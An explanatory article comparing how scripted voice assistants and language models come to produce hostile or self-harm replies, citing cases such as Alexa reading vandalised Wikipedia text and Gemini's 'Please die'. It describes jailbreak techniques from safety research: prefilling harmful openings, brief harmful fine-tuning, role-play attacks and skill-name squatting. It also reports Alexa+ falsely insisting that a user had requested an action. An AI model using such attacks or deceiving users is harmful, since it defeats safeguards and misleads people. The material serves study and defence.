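# Why conversational systems suddenly produce hostile or self-harm content: language models and scripted assistants compared

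## What is a sudden hostile reply, and where do an assistant's words come from?

Conversational assistants are programs that take spoken or typed requests in everyday language and answer in the same way. People use them to set timers, look up facts, draft letters and do homework, and most replies are unremarkable. Occasionally, an assistant answers an ordinary request with an insult, a threat or a suggestion that the user harm themselves.

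In 2019 a British woman asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, about the cardiac cycle, and it urged her to kill herself. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the wording matched a passage someone had added to Wikipedia's article on the subject that June.

In 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini was helping a graduate student in Michigan with homework on the problems of ageing adults when it sent him a message that ended "Please die. Please.", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Gemini runs on a language model, a neural network that writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so the model generated the message itself.

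These events may have felt much the same to the two users, but they have little in common technically. The Alexa of 2019 was a scripted assistant. It matched a request to a programmed function and replied with a written template or with retrieved text, which it fetched at that moment from a web page, database or feed.

### What counts as a sudden hostile reply

A sudden hostile reply is text that attacks the user or encourages self-harm when the request did not invite it. Attacks include insults, threats and statements that the user is worthless, but not mere rudeness. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user* describes a borderline case. Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, turned on a light unprompted, insisted that the user had requested it, and was so sarcastic that the user twice had to tell it to be straightforward. The reply was false and irritating, but it contained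 no threat or wish for the user to be harmed.

A hostile reply is sudden when it differs sharply from the replies just before it. Gemini's threat to the student in Michigan was sudden because their discussion had been ordinary until then. Harm can also build up over weeks. A chatbot might agree a little more each day with a lonely user's despair, or support a delusion until the user acts on it, without ever sending a message that would shock a stranger. Investigators have to read the whole history in such gradual cases. When a hostile reply is sudden, a screenshot of one exchange is enough to show the fault, though it rarely shows the cause.

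Some users want hostile text. A comedian may ask for a roast, a novelist may ask for a cruel villain, and some people try to trick a chatbot into abuse for fun. The operator may still regard the result as a fault, but the request partly explains it.

Failure to help someone in a crisis is also a separate problem. If a user writes about wanting to die and the assistant changes the subject, it needs to be taught to recognise distress and offer help. But if it encourages the user to act on that wish, the reply does fall under the definition, because a person who describes despair has not invited such encouragement.

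### One request through a scripted assistant

Amazon's *Understand Custom Skills*, a guide for programmers, uses the example of someone in Seattle asking a sample function named Tide Pooler when the tide comes in. Amazon calls such functions skills. They are roughly like apps on a phone, and outside developers build many of them.

The exchange begins with the wake word, usually "Alexa", although owners can choose "Amazon", "Echo" or "Computer". The device then streams the user's speech to Amazon's servers, as Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?* explains, and almost everything that follows happens there. Automatic speech recognition converts the sound into text. Every later step uses that text rather than the recording, so any mishearing carries through.

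Next the system guesses what the user wants. This guess is the intent, which Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* defines as a representation of the action that fulfils the request. An intent can have slots, which are blanks for details such as a date or a city. The developer of a skill lists its intents in advance and gives sample phrases for each. For a custom skill, these phrases typically cover every way a user might phrase the same request. In the tide example, "get high tide" corresponds to the intent OneShotTideIntent. The user has not mentioned a city, so the skill asks for one and waits.

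This user named the skill. When a user just asks about the tide, the system also has to choose which skill should answer. Amazon Science's *The Scalable Neural Architecture behind Alexa’s Ability to Select Skills* described the method in 2018, when Alexa had more than 40,000 skills, dozens of which could answer a question about recipes. A neural network called Shortlister scores the request against every skill and keeps the best candidates. It considers which skills the user has enabled, so two people who ask the same question may reach different skills. A second network, HypRank, then reorders the shortlist. Its inputs include the system's confidence in each candidate's intent and other signals from the context.

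So a scripted assistant can contain a good deal of machine learning, but those networks select the reply rather than write it.

The words come from the skill. Amazon's servers send it a structured request with the intent and the slots, and the skill's code, which may run on the developer's own computers, sends back a response. In *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022), Seymour, Coté and Such of King's College London describe the conversation as a finite state machine, a fixed set of situations with a fixed set of moves between them. Their example, a game in which the user guesses the outcome of a coin flip, has four states and five permitted transitions. Someone with access to the code of a skill like that could print out everything it will ever say.

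Tide Pooler's answer has the form "Today in Seattle, the first high tide will be at…". The developer wrote that sentence as a template, and the program fills in the city and the time. A template can be wrong or in poor taste, but it stays the same until someone edits it.

Retrieved text is much less predictable. Developers can't write a template for every fact a user might ask about, so the assistant answers open-ended questions by finding a passage elsewhere and reading it out. Seymour and colleagues note that skills can also fetch content from external services, in which case the skill's code doesn't contain the words the user hears. Those words may have been written by an encyclopedia editor, a news agency, or a stranger who recently changed a web page.

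The last step is text-to-speech, which converts text into Alexa's voice. The voice is the same whether the text came from Amazon, an outside developer or a web page. This helps explain why the woman who had asked about the heart told newspapers that the assistant "just went rogue", even though a person had written the offending words.

### The same request through a language model

Scripted assistants are rigid. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on the Amazon technology blog All Things Distributed, says that "pattern matching and intent classification" forced developers to anticipate exact phrases and users to remember set phrases. A language model needs no list of phrases because it has no fixed set of functions to match them to.

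If the Seattle user asks a language model the tide question, the operator's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The context begins with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model to be brief and friendly and to avoid certain subjects. The conversation so far and any retrieved text come next, and the new question usually comes last. The software splits all this into tokens, each a word or part of a word.

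From the context the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds many tens of thousands of them. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favors higher-scoring tokens. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. The formula never gives a token zero probability, although many operators discard the least likely tokens before choosing.

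The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose it draws "Today". The software adds that token to the context, the network computes new probabilities, and the software draws again. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models write out their reasoning in this way before they write the answer.

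The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If each of 200 tokens had a 90 per cent chance, that exact reply would appear less than once in a billion attempts. Most of the alternatives would give the same information in slightly different words, but some would not. Amazon acknowledges in its technical account of Alexa+ that language models can be unpredictable and "often give different answers to the same questions". A scripted assistant gives exactly the same reply each time if its template and tide table stay the same.

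Before the user sees the reply, it may pass through an output filter, a separate program that checks the text and can block or replace it. A spoken assistant then converts the text to speech, as before.

The model's probabilities come from training, not from a file of finished replies. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing. At each point the network predicts the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The collection contains both kindness and abuse, and a network that predicts it well has to be able to continue both. A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, and it may follow a question with more questions. The second stage, post-training, teaches it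 to behave as a helpful assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust the numbers so that highly rated kinds of reply become more likely. This produces the model's usual persona, the character that its replies express. The numbers then usually stay fixed while the public uses the model, and only the context and the random selection of tokens change from one request to the next.

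### Hybrid assistants

A language model cannot get today's tide times from its training. If asked the Seattle question on its own, it may reply that it lacks this information, or it may give a plausible but false time. Many products are therefore now hybrid assistants, in which a language model can also call programmed functions or quote retrieved pages. For the tide question, the model first writes a call to a tide function, with Seattle as the place. The function returns a time, the surrounding software adds it to the context, and the model writes a sentence that includes it.

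Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, uses language models that Amazon has connected to tens of thousands of services and devices. A model can string several function calls together, for instance to book a restaurant table and then text a friend about it. To keep answers about current events accurate, Amazon arranged to use material from the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other news outlets. Software routes each request to whichever model suits it, including Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, so two questions in a row may go to different models.

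Alexa+ has spread quickly. Testing began in February 2025, and a year later Amazon opened it to all US Prime subscribers (MacRumors, *Amazon's Alexa+ Now Free for All U.S. Prime Members*, 2026). By August 2026 it was available in nine other countries (Engadget, *Amazon's Alexa+ AI assistant is now free*), and early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026 (ケータイ Watch, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*, 2026).

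The number of users is less certain. In March 2026 an Amazon executive told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* that "tens of millions" of members were using Alexa+. In October Amazon (2026) wrote that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences". The second figure probably covers more than the voice assistant, because in May Amazon had given the Alexa name to its shopping chatbot, formerly Rufus. Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026) shows how large that product is alone. By either figure, hybrids are now common in households.

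The older kind of assistant is still in use. Trock (2026) reports in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* that some users found Alexa+ so erratic that they went back to the previous version.

A hybrid also makes it harder to tell where a sentence came from. One spoken answer may combine a time from a database, a line from a newspaper and a remark generated by the model, all in the same voice. If one of those sentences attacks the user, the repair might mean correcting a template, dropping a web source or retraining a model, and a different company might be responsible for each. Someone first has to find out where the harmful sentence came from and when it was written.

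## How can a scripted assistant tell someone to harm themselves?

A scripted assistant can deliver an existing threat, though it cannot compose one. It may fetch a harmful passage from a web page or repeat sentences that other users typed. It may also misrecognize a spoken request and run a function the user did not want.

### A vandalised encyclopedia page

The woman in the 2019 case was Danni Morritt, a 29-year-old student paramedic from Doncaster. While revising, she asked an Echo Dot, one of Amazon's Alexa speakers, about the cardiac cycle, the sequence of events in a single heartbeat. According to GearBrain, the answer began normally. The speaker then said that the beating of the heart was the worst process in the human body because living people use up natural resources, and it told her to end her life "for the greater good".

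IBTimes UK's *Amazon Echo goes off-script and instructs user to commit suicide* also reports that Alexa confirmed it was reading from Wikipedia and gave the same reply when Morritt had her husband listen. An assistant reading stored text would be expected to repeat it exactly.

The evidence for a real fault is fairly good, though a reader might reasonably suspect a hoax because the story came from a news agency and first ran in The Sun, a tabloid. The reply was captured on video. Using Wikipedia's public log of changes to its articles, The Washington Times traced the matching passage to a user with an internet address in India, who edited the page several times in June 2019. According to the log, the passage was removed within hours. Amazon told the newspaper that it had investigated "this error" and fixed it, which amounts to accepting that the device gave the reply. Amazon did not explain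 how the text had reached Alexa or what it had changed to fix the error.

The tabloids ran the story in December, six months after Wikipedia's volunteers had removed the passage. If Morritt's conversation with Alexa took place that month, as GearBrain's account implies, Alexa can't have been reading the live page. It most likely read a saved copy that an automatic process had made during the few hours when the vandalism was visible, and that nobody had refreshed since. Amazon has never confirmed this.

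Copying of this kind still goes wrong. In August 2026, someone edited Wikipedia's article on Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to say that an assassin had killed him. The false claim lasted 42 minutes (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life*), but Google Search had already copied it. Google's information card on Altman, which uses a short summary from Wikipedia, now included a date of death (McNeal, 2026, *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*). Google said that nobody there had made the change by hand and that vandalism of public sources "can affect the information that appears in Search" (NDTV, 2026, *Google Search Error Shows Sam Altman As Dead*). Many people look up Altman, so the error was noticed the same day, but a strange sentence about the heartbeat could stay in a copy for months before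 a student asked about it.

### How a warning becomes an instruction

Retrieved text can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with the source. The BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* reports that in 2021 a girl who had been doing physical challenges from a teacher's YouTube videos asked Alexa for another. Alexa replied with one it had "found on the web", which involved touching a coin to a live plug. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, later wrote that her daughter was too smart to try it.

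The words came from Our Community Now, a Colorado website that had published them as a warning. The Independent's *Why Amazon Alexa told a 10-year-old to do a deadly challenge* reports that the article called the stunt "stupid" and "disturbing". Fatherly's *Alexa Told A Kid To Stick A Penny in a Live Plug* quotes enough of the article to show that Alexa stopped after one sentence, which began "The challenge is simple" and described the stunt. The next sentence mocked the internet fame that the sparks were supposed to bring, and after it came, in brackets, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!"

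The assistant probably omitted the warning at least partly because it matched the girl's request less closely than the extracted sentence did. She had asked for a challenge, and that sentence contained the word and described one, while the warning did neither. A program that looks for the passage most like an answer will tend to pick the instruction and leave out the caution.

Amazon has not published the method that Alexa used here, but one standard way of ranking text makes the difficulty easy to see. Ram, Gabriel and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, list it among the techniques that student teams used in an Amazon chatbot contest. The program gives each word a weight, high for rare words and low for common ones, and compares the request $q$ with a passage $d$:

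$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{\sum_t q_t d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t q_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t d_t^2}}$$

Here $q_t$ and $d_t$ are the weights of word $t$ in the request and the passage. A word that does not occur has a weight of zero. A score of 1 means the two contain the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose a user asks "can we eat these mushrooms", and the weights are 3 for "mushrooms", 2 for "eat" and 0.1 for each of the other words. The passage "eat these mushrooms" scores 0.999, and "Do not eat these mushrooms" scores 0.998. "Not" is the most important word for the user, but it barely changes the score because common words get low weights. Neural networks that compare whole sentences can do better, but no method of reading a passage can account for a warning outside it.

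Fact-checking sites are especially easy to misquote, since they have to state a false claim in order to refute it. In October 2024 a reader alerted Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, to an answer from Alexa, which had said, "From fullfact.org", that a research facility in Alaska had generated recent displays of the Northern Lights. Full Fact had published that claim only to debunk it. When its staff tried other questions, Alexa falsely said, again citing Full Fact, that members of parliament could claim £50 for a breakfast and that the prime minister was boycotting diplomatic relations with Israel.

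Almost all of Full Fact's articles begin with two boxes, one for the claim and one for the verdict. Full Fact thought Alexa had read only the claim, but could not be certain because Amazon had not explained the error. The fault did not affect every article. Alexa correctly reported that Nurofen tablets do not contain graphene oxide. Google Assistant also gave the same false account of the Northern Lights when Full Fact's staff asked specifically what fullfact.org said about them.

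Alexa soon stopped giving the wrong answers that Full Fact had reported, but Amazon's repairs appear to have been narrow. Full Fact's *Amazon's Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes tests later that month in which new questions produced five more debunked claims, this time attributed to Australian and Philippine fact-checkers. One was that the US Food and Drug Administration had said there was no evidence that the mpox virus exists. Amazon then acknowledged that its systems had pulled the responses "out of context from their sources", and those answers changed too. Answers can also mislead by leaving out a date. When asked whether Apple had said it would remove the messaging app Telegram from iPhones, Alexa replied that it had, possibly because of a 2018 article that was correct when published.

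None of these false claims told anyone to harm themselves, but they show that the coin stunt was not an isolated case. An accurate, responsible page can still contain a sentence that, read on its own, means the opposite of the page as a whole.

### Misheard requests and the wrong skill

A scripted assistant can also unsettle people when all its stored words and sounds are harmless. In early 2018, owners of Echo speakers reported that Alexa was laughing at them. NPR (2018) quotes one user who had been trying to turn off some lights that kept coming back on. After the third request, the user wrote, Alexa "stopped responding and instead did an evil laugh".

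The laugh was a feature that users could request. Amazon said that Alexa could in rare circumstances mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh" (Fortune, 2018). The company replaced that phrase with "Alexa, can you laugh?" Once a speaker has been activated, a stray sound has to resemble only one syllable to pass for "laugh", so a longer command should cause fewer accidents. Amazon also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, which would not prevent a mishearing but would tell a startled owner why it was laughing.

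Mishearing is a good explanation for the laughter that followed an unrelated command. Bloomberg News' *Amazon working to fix randomly laughing Alexa speakers* (2018) notes that other owners heard it without giving any command. For Amazon's explanation to cover those cases, the speaker must have woken by mistake and then wrongly detected a request to laugh.

Speakers do wake by mistake. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) tested them with television programmes, news and other recorded speech, and counted 99 accidental activations for the wake word "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". A car horn in an episode of *The Simpsons* set off one speaker. But some of the laughter remains unexplained. A user quoted in Language Log's *Alexa laughs* (2018) heard no chime to show that the device had woken, and an owner in Fortune's report thought the laugh was not Alexa's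 usual one. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) pointed out that Amazon did not address complaints of laughter without any voice prompt.

Speech recognition also makes a scripted assistant's responses less repeatable, even though its templates are fixed. *The Smart² Speaker Blocker* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers played Alexa identical audio files over a reliable connection and got different transcripts. They also found 24 words that Alexa misheard often and consistently.

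An attacker can exploit consistent errors by publishing a skill under the name that Alexa is likely to hear. *SkillFence* (2022) gives the example of a user who says "open Fitbit" and gets a malicious skill called Phitbit. People also misspeak, saying "the truth bank skill" for "the true bank skill", for example, and an attacker can register those names too. Researchers worried mainly about stolen passwords, but a skill opened this way could just as easily contain abuse.

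An assistant can open the wrong skill even when it transcribes the request perfectly. *SkillBot* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2021) collected the example phrases that developers list on their skills' web pages and found 4,487 phrases that two or more skills shared. Seven skills listed "Give me a random fact". The researchers then disabled every skill and sent each phrase to Alexa as typed text, which ruled out mishearing. For 2,430 of the phrases (54 per cent), Alexa opened a skill that did not list the phrase.

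Of the 4,487 shared phrases, 581 belonged both to skills for children and to skills for a general audience. For 157 of these, Alexa opened the general-audience skill instead of the children's one. "Start human body quiz", for example, belonged to a children's skill and to a game whose developer had marked it as containing mature content.

The same researchers found a skill called My Burns that told users they were ugly enough to scare a toilet. Someone who asked for a comic insult may enjoy that, but someone who opened the skill by accident would hear an unprovoked attack in Alexa's usual voice. Le and colleagues do not report that this happened with My Burns. The skill was in Amazon's Kids category, however, so a child could have found it without any misfire. Outside developers can also change a skill's replies after Amazon has approved it, so a harmless skill may not stay harmless. If the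 complaint in WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* also resulted from a misfire, the problem extends to the newer Alexa+.

### Replies collected from users

Writing replies is slow, so some companies have let the public do it. In SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot app, a user types a phrase and the reply that should follow it, and the app can later give that reply to someone else who types something similar. This is still close to a pure script, since it consists of stored sentences attached to expected inputs, but thousands of strangers write it. If one of them teaches the app to answer "hello" with an insult, it can give that insult to other users who greet it.

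Amazon tried a more cautious version with Alexa Answers, a website where invited customers could answer questions that Alexa had been unable to answer. Amazon said that Alexa might give a submitted answer to the next person who asked. Other users could rate the answers, and those with higher ratings came up more often. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* reports that, after the coin stunt made the news, Alexa first responded to a question about the penny challenge with "I don't know that one", then described a way of saving money after further attempts. A customer had submitted that answer within hours of the story breaking. The answer was harmless, and it may even have kept Alexa from using a worse one from a web page.

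The chatbots in the Alexa Prize, a contest Amazon announced in 2016, were less scripted. University teams built them to discuss films, sport or politics with Alexa customers. A customer who said "let's chat" reached one of the bots at random. No team could script such open-ended conversations, so many bots combined several methods. A program might look for a written rule that fitted the user's remark, search a collection of existing dialogue if it found none, and use a neural network to generate a reply if that search also failed.

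Much of the available dialogue came from film subtitles and from Reddit, a discussion site. Reddit threads are convenient because when a user says something like an existing comment, the bot can answer with the response beneath it. But Ram and colleagues, who ran the contest for Amazon, warned that such material was often unsuitable, particularly when a program takes a single exchange out of context.

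In 2017 one of the bots told a customer, "Kill your foster parents." In an angry review on Amazon's website, the customer called the experience "a whole new level of creepy". Dastin (2018), in *'Kill your foster parents'*, reports that an inquiry traced the sentence to a Reddit post, which the bot had quoted without its context. His account relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Amazon declined to discuss specific cases, but in a statement quoted by IFLScience it accepted that a bot might "accidentally ingest or learn from something inappropriate".

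Harmful output can be easier to trace when a bot repeats text it has ingested than when it has learned from that text. The bot that mentioned foster parents had repeated a post that investigators could find and read. A team at Heriot-Watt University in Scotland used Reddit comments to train its bot to chat, and the bot developed what Dastin describes as a nasty personality. When training has shaped a bot's general manner, there may be no single comment to delete.

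Microsoft's Tay was even less like a scripted assistant. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman. The company promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Some users set out to make it abusive. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the account was parroting racist remarks within hours and later produced its own. Microsoft took it down within a day, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* reports that it had sent more than 96,000 tweets by then.

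In the apology that Neowin quotes, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that the team had installed "a lot of filtering", studied how varied groups of people used Tay and stress-tested it. He attributed the abuse to a coordinated attack that exploited a weakness in the system. The users who provoked Tay had reason to expect abuse, so those exchanges fall outside the definition of a sudden hostile reply. But other people could see the tweets, and a system that learns from everyone can repeat one group's abuse to someone who did nothing to provoke it.

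It is unclear how many of Tay's worst tweets were repetition. When Tay composed its own, the exact sentences may never have existed before, and in those cases it was more like a language model than like the Alexa that answered Morritt.

### Checking words but not meaning

The words in the Wikipedia passage, the coin stunt, the debunked claims and the Reddit post existed before the user spoke, so someone could in principle have read them and seen the danger. The assistants could estimate whether a passage was relevant, and some filtered offensive language, but none assessed what a sentence would mean to the person about to hear it.

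A list of forbidden words is a poor substitute. The coin passage mentions a phone charger, an outlet and a penny, all words every assistant needs. Blocking "kill" would have stopped the heartbeat passage and the remark about foster parents, but also any explanation of how antibiotics kill bacteria. Ram and colleagues ran into this trade-off during the Alexa Prize. A broad list blocked too many innocent replies, while a carefully chosen one missed too many offensive ones.

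They also used labelled examples to train programs to recognise different kinds of offensive text. At the settings they reported, the best of these caught 90 per cent of profanity but only 40 per cent of insults. Profanity usually depends on particular words, whereas people can insult each other without using rude words.

Later teams took similar precautions. The bot in *Gunrock 2.0* (2020) combined written templates, text retrieved from the internet and generated replies, and it checked the retrieved text for profanity. *Viola* (2021) reports that the offensive-speech classifier in Amazon's toolkit was so sensitive that it flagged "i kicked his butt in Mario Kart".

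The Heriot-Watt team added safeguards to steer its bot away from risky subjects, but the bot still recited Wikipedia's entry on masturbation to a customer. Another Alexa Prize bot described sex with words such as "deeper", which are too common to put on a blocklist. A person familiar with that incident told Dastin that it was "almost impossible" to catch such a reply with machine learning.

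## Why can a language model trained to be polite still turn hostile?

A language model's pretraining text contains abuse, so unlike a scripted assistant, it can compose a threat that nobody has written before. Post-training makes abuse very unlikely in the assistant's replies, but several experiments suggest that the model is still able to write it.

### What post-training leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2 medium, a small and now old model, before and after direct preference optimization. This kind of post-training uses pairs of replies to make the better reply in each pair more probable. It made the model less toxic, but it only bypassed the abilities behind the toxic text rather than removing them, and the researchers found a simple way to bring the toxicity back.

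In chat models, much of what post-training changes is the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which opened its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. The base version, which had only been through pretraining, answered 68.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, that figure fell to 2.1 per cent. The base model could already continue a refusal, so post-training mostly had to make it open its replies with one.

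In the opposite experiment, the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer. The polite models' rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent as the opening grew longer.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training does little to change the later words of a reply. People who write example replies rarely write one that starts harmfully and then breaks off. When raters score a model's own replies, almost none start harmfully, so the model is almost never penalised for what would follow such a start.

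Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training changes the later tokens of a refusal so little. Training raises the score of the correct next token roughly in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it, so the correction is large at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the rest of it a high probability, which leaves little to correct. Their proof assumes that the later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but only to around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency rather than the exact behavior of these models.

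Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples. Six adjustments to its internal numbers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Six adjustments can't teach a model to write harmful text from nothing, so most of the ability must have been already there.

A model can still stop partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as such a reply goes on, and that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the reply made the model more likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on examples that start badly and then recover. Newer assistants may therefore be better protected than the Llama models of 2023 and 2024.

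### Deleting the ability to answer harmfully

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to find and delete the weights (a model's internal numbers) that produce harmful answers. They worked on three chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, one from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

They first disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For every weight $W$ they then calculated a score:

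$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here $L$ is higher when the model assigns the harmful answers a lower probability. Setting a weight to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-I(W)$, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make those answers less probable. The researchers did a similar calculation with 412 harmless tasks and excluded any weight that mattered for them. They then pruned the remaining candidates, which means they set those weights to zero.

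The list contained about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

The researchers tested the models with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and had a program rate the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, usable harmful content. One jailbreak told the model to play an unscrupulous character. Under this attack, pruning cut the harm scores, averaged over ten languages, by more than 99 per cent in all three models. A harsher test disabled refusal and supplied the first words of a harmful answer. The pruned Llama model still scored 0.35 on this test, compared with 0.67 before pruning. Pruning had badly damaged the ability to produce harmful content but had not removed it, and many of the pruned models' answers were repetitive nonsense.

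The most important result for hostile replies is that different types of harm shared weights. The researchers identified weights from one type, such as writing malicious software, after removing every example that overlapped with the type they planned to test. Pruning those weights also sharply reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and sexual content. A model does not seem to have a separate set of weights for abuse that a developer could delete without affecting anything else.

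The control experiments make it unlikely that deleting just any small set of weights would have had the same effect. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and pruning the next weights on the list helped less. The method also failed to isolate factual knowledge. Pruning the weights for answering trivia questions reduced the model's other abilities along with its trivia performance.

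The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it. An assistant needs this ability to avoid cruelty and to help people who have suffered it. But the pruned Llama model refused 70 per cent of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2 per cent. Training the pruned models on 30 harmful examples also brought back much of the old behaviour.

Orgad and colleagues also found that post-training does more than add refusals. They tested versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training, with refusals disabled and pruning limited to a loss of 10 percentage points in trivia accuracy. Pruning could reduce the harm score by 38.5 per cent in the version that had only learned from example replies, and by 94.1 per cent in the version that had also been through preference training. Post-training apparently concentrates the critical parts of the ability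 to produce harmful content in a small group of weights, which makes them easier to separate from the rest but doesn't remove them.

All these experiments used harmful requests, and an insult in reply to a homework question may arise differently. Orgad and colleagues found one sign of this in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow, unrelated topic makes it broadly harmful. Pruning the weights for harmful answers only occasionally reduced this misalignment, which depended mainly on another small set of weights.

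### How likely is the first hostile word?

An ability that remains in the weights does nothing until the software draws a token that uses it. The sampling formula, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, shows how often that should happen. The sum at the bottom is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{p_{\text{hostile}}}{p_{\text{polite}}} = e^{-(z_{\text{polite}} - z_{\text{hostile}})/T}$$

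Suppose a reply could open with a polite token or with a hostile one whose score, or logit, is nine lower. At a temperature of 1, the hostile token is $e^{-9}$ times as likely as the polite one, or about 1.2 in 10,000. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces that ratio to about 2.6 in a million, which makes the hostile token about 47 times rarer.

Even that is not negligible for a popular product. If a service sent a billion replies a day, each with this gap and an almost certain polite opening, about 2,600 would start with the hostile token.

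Most operators can prevent this by excluding unlikely tokens from the choice. One common method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent, and discards the rest. If the polite opening has a probability of 0.6 at a temperature of 1, the hostile one has about 0.00007, so it will almost certainly be discarded and its probability will become exactly zero. Another method keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the top 50.

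Truncation only helps while the hostile token is unlikely. If something in the context makes it one of the few most likely tokens, the software keeps it and slightly raises its probability, because it rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one.

Once a language model produces one hostile token, another becomes more likely, because in human writing a sentence that starts with contempt seldom ends with kind advice. The same tendency keeps the model on topic when it writes a recipe. Lyu and colleagues observed probabilities rising in this way for both harmful answers and refusals.

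### Are such replies random glitches?

Accidental errors at every word cannot plausibly explain a hostile reply, though people often call one a random glitch. If each token in a 60-token attack had odds of 1.2 in 10,000, the whole attack would have about one chance in $10^{234}$. Such errors would also produce gibberish rather than grammatical abuse aimed at the reader.

A better version of the idea is that the model sampled one hostile token by chance and then kept its later text consistent with it. This could happen, and the coherence of the later sentences is no evidence against it. But a single token probably isn't enough. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, harmful continuations became common only as the supplied opening got longer, so an accidental attack would require the model to miss several early chances to recover.

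Suppose a hostile reply needs three unlikely draws, in which the hostile token's logit is 9, then 6, then 3 below that of the best polite alternative. At a temperature of 1, the probability of all three is at most $e^{-18}$, about 1.5 in 100 million. If something in the conversation narrows each gap by 3, the upper bound rises to $e^{-9}$, about 1.2 in 10,000, or roughly 8,000 times higher. These gaps are invented, but they show how a modest push from the context, repeated over a few tokens, can make a hostile reply far more likely than unlucky sampling alone would.

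A long, coherent attack suggests that the context had already made hostility more likely. The inference is stronger if the operator limits the model to the most likely next words, because an unlikely opening then can't be chosen at all. Which user gets the message, and when, still depends on chance. Perhaps one in a thousand people with the same context would see it.

To find out why a model produced a particular hostile reply, its operator would need the full context, including the system prompt and any text the user couldn't see, as well as the exact model version, temperature and truncation rule. The operator could then compute the probability of each token in the reply. They could also run the same context many thousands of times, then remove one part at a time and see whether the rate of hostile replies falls. If hostility appeared once in a thousand runs and disappeared when one paragraph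 was removed, that paragraph would be part of the cause. If it never appeared again in millions of runs, the original reply could have been an extremely rare draw or the result of a fault outside the model.

### The Assistant as one character among many

A context can push a model towards hostility without containing any abuse. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a model has to learn how different people talk, including unpleasant ones. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, everything in the context, including the reply so far, is evidence about who is speaking. When a helpful assistant suddenly insults someone, the model has started to predict a different character's words.

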